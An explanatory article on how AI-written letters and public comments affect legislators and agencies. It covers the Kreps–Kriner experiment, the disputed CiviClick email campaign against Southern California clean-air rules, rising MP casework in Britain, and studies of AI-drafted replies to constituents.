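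Machine-written letters could mislead a legislator about how urgent an issue is and which side most people are on. If 40 constituents write about a gun bill, evenly split, and a campaign adds 60 invented letters against it, the legislator sees 100 letters instead of 40, and a majority of 80 to 20 against the bill instead of a tie. Kreps and Kriner sent each legislator far too few letters to produce this effect, but they think a real campaign could. They see the same danger for government agencies, which invite public comments before they make rules.

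### What officials could do about it

Kriner told The New Republic that legislators may have to discount the volume of mail they receive and rely more on town halls and opinion polls. Kreps hoped that software could identify machine-written text. OpenAI was then experimenting with watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's output that a program can later detect. Both also recommended digital literacy, so that readers learn to recognise a chatbot's style and check what they are told. In 2023 they wrote that with suitable guardrails democracies could withstand the technology and perhaps even gain from it.

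Polls and town halls can replace only part of what letters provided. Polls count people who barely care about an issue alongside those who care a great deal, and town halls favour people with a free evening. Technical remedies look weaker still. A watermark works only if whoever runs the model adds one, and John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany pointed out to Gothamist that anyone can get the code for many chatbots. Kreps told an audience in May 2023 that people "cannot discern the difference" between human and AI-generated writing, so it is hard to see what a literacy course on spotting AI text would teach.

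A legislator also needs to know whether the sender exists and holds the opinion in the letter, and detecting machine-written text doesn't establish either. A filter for such text would throw away a letter from a real constituent who struggles with formal English and asked a chatbot for help, but it would let through a forged letter that a person had typed.

### Alarm and doubts

Steve Israel, a former congressman, wrote about the study for The New Republic. He found the results "especially alarming" and concluded that legislators had been "conned by code". He recalled that his congressional staff could fairly easily pick out pre-printed postcards, automated emails and robocalls. That experience makes his alarm worth taking seriously, but he also wrote that the experiment "proves" it is now virtually impossible to separate fake sentiment from heartfelt sentiment, which a count of replies can't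 prove.

Kaehny was less impressed, telling Gothamist that the study was "a toe in the water" and "kind of old school", given how fast the technology was moving. A newer model would be much less likely to make mistakes such as introducing Rebecca Johnson as a single father. But after ChatGPT came out, most aides knew what a machine could write. Better letters would raise the response rate and warier readers would lower it, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to the gap today.

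Susan Lerner, director of the campaign group Common Cause New York, questioned the focus on email. She said legislators spend more time reaching people on social media, and she considered bots there the more serious threat. She also expected politicians to trust email less and turn to meeting people in person, which is close to Kriner's prediction. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought it was too late to pause the development of language models, but she thought engineers might find ways to filter AI-written emails.

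Kreps presented the study to the president's science advisers within two months, on 19 May 2023. She also proposed that legislators' offices use language models themselves, to filter out inauthentic messages and to connect them with constituents.

Later researchers have asked how the technology affects people who write to legislators. Schiff and colleagues planned an online experiment in which some American adults would read about how language models can produce political emails and others would not. The researchers would then compare how effective each group thought emailing a representative was. People who assume that their letter will look fake may not bother to send it, and then legislators hear less from the public even if nobody forges anything. In early survey results published by Purdue University, however, people supported the use of generative AI in political communication despite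 their doubts, possibly because they expect it to improve or see no better alternative. The same research suggests that easy-to-use AI tools still leave politics out of reach for many people who have historically had little chance to be heard.

### The emails against California's clean-air rules

The best-known case that resembles what the study warned about comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of public comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

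Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

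The district's staff became suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether the comments were theirs. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about the ones sent in their names.

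Three of the five people who answered disowned their messages, which is enough to show that something went wrong but too few to show how often. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of forged messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, since people who learn that a stranger has used their name have more reason to reply than people who remember clicking a button.

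It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed that it offers AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district itself never definitively concluded that AI had generated the comments. The headline on the Los Angeles Times reprint therefore overstates the evidence.

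Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink boasted that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide". But he made that claim in a sponsored article in a trade magazine, and both he and CiviClick had a service to sell. The board was also under plenty of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances. *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, Floodlight's report on the meeting, describes members' concerns about costs to property owners and strain on the electric grid. Members also agreed, by 7 votes to 4, to consider weaker options. Two members would have had to switch sides for the original rules to pass, and nobody has shown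 that the emails swayed either of them.

In February 2026 advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. The following month 22 state and local officials made a similar request, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign targeting clean air rules* (2026). They also asked for an investigation of a second campaign, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the comments submitted under their names. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in March.

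Unlike the Cornell emails, the disputed ones in California carried the names of real residents. A real name passes a check against the voter roll, but the person named can say they didn't write the email. In North Carolina, Takemura reports, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. The officials found out by replying, whereas the Cornell experiment counted a reply as a sign that an office had been taken in.

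### British MPs and real constituents

In Britain, most of the people sending the letters are real. Claudia Davey, who worked in an MP's office for 18 months, describes a large and growing number of campaign emails that constituents send by clicking a button, filling in a form or pasting a block of text. Her office needed hours to answer messages that had each taken under a minute to send. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) relays one staffer's estimate that half of all emails to that office contain AI content.

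That figure is one person's impression of one inbox, and people are poor at recognising machine text. It also doesn't show that AI is why there is so much mail. Lilly (2026), in *Casework Crisis*, notes that the body reviewing MPs' pay was already worried about "inexorably" growing casework nearly two decades ago. The Welsh MP Ben Lake opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and opens about 150 now, and he says the pandemic "changed everything". Lilly's other explanations include declining public services and confusion about which part of the state handles what.

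Davey also cites a 2026 survey in which 64% of MPs' staff were struggling to meet the demands of the job, compared with less than half the year before. PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* covers the same survey, of 627 staff, and does not mention AI. One of the survey's organisers told PoliticsHome that people turn to MPs because cuts have hit advice centres. But Davey reports that staff estimated email had doubled in a year. AI makes emails easier to write, which could help explain such a sudden increase, while a slow decline in public services is a less obvious explanation.

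Davey calls the problem "agentic flooding", a term from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan's *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026). They define it as AI agents straining a government service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests it receives. They searched 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a change in demand. In 87% of them, the mechanism was the ease of producing text with AI. One German court received submissions of more than 4,000 pages. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few were organised hostile campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations. Schmitz and colleagues warn that their method can't establish that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed.

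A real constituent who uses a chatbot misleads an MP much less than an invented one does. If 60 real people send AI-written letters against a bill, 60 people do oppose it, and the MP is wrong only about how much they care, because a letter that took a minute with a chatbot can look like an hour's work. Kreps and Kriner's concern about urgency therefore applies in Britain too, though their experiment was about impostors.

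In February 2026 Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator who shares this worry, introduced a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, according to Planning Magazine. The bill would help agencies deal with campaigns that use invented people, but if they applied it to every letter drafted by a chatbot, they would ignore real residents too. Identity checks would target forgery more directly. They could be as simple as asking for a postcode, which would stop a careless campaign but not one with a voter database. For the most exposed services, Schmitz and colleagues recommend proper digital identity systems, which would also let a government limit how many requests each person can make.

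Any such check brings back some of the effort that AI removed. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) lists letters to elected representatives among the things governments have long rationed through inconvenience. The charity fears that officials will respond to AI by making access harder again without much thought. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments added obstacles in 14 of their 84 cases, and note that fees and in-person appointments are hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers.

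### Letting a machine write the reply

Kreps has also tested her proposal to the president's advisers that legislators use language models to cope with their mail. For *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), she and three colleagues asked 120 Americans with an interest in politics to play legislative staff. Each answered three emails based on real open letters about subjects such as health insurance and climate change. A third of the participants wrote unaided, a third could get suggested sentences from GPT-3, and a third could get a complete draft from it.

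Participants given complete drafts finished all three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for those without help. Suggested sentences saved almost no time, because participants kept stopping to choose between them. Other people rated the replies that began as full drafts more helpful. But about three-quarters of the words in those replies came from GPT-3, and in 31 of 120 cases the participant sent the draft unchanged. Participants who used sentence suggestions felt more in control of what they wrote. The researchers had deliberately avoided very divisive topics, and no legislator's seat depended on the replies, so a real office might edit more carefully.

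A second project, by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, studied the people who receive legislators' replies. According to the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), participants read several replies and rated whether they could trust the legislator. Each participant saw one reply from a person with AI support, one from AI under close human supervision, and one from AI alone, plus either an ordinary human reply or boilerplate. Only some learned which replies AI had drafted. Boilerplate did badly, while the AI-assisted replies raised trust, especially when a human had been involved. Another experiment compared relevant replies with irrelevant ones, since a model can also write nonsense. Fu and colleagues note that poor output, such as repetitive text, can erode constituents' trust.

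*Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) reports results in the same direction. Replies from civil servants that AI had modified scored higher for politeness, satisfaction and trust, with a smaller gain in clarity.

British voters are less keen when asked about the idea in general. Davey cites a poll in which almost half of respondents opposed MPs using AI in any capacity. MPs disagree too. The member for Northampton South, who gets more than 500 emails a week, defended the practice in an article for PoliticsHome, but the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty told the same website that using ChatGPT to answer constituents "makes a mockery" of an MP's role. The poll and the experiments may not conflict, because the poll's respondents were judging AI in the abstract, whereas Kreps and Jakesch's participants could compare an AI-assisted letter with the boilerplate a busy office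 might otherwise send.

The GovLab doubts that better replies will make legislators listen more closely. An office that lets a model draft its answers can thank every correspondent by name without anyone taking in what they wrote. Because such an office would also answer real and invented constituents alike, a researcher who repeated the Cornell experiment there would learn almost nothing from the response rate.
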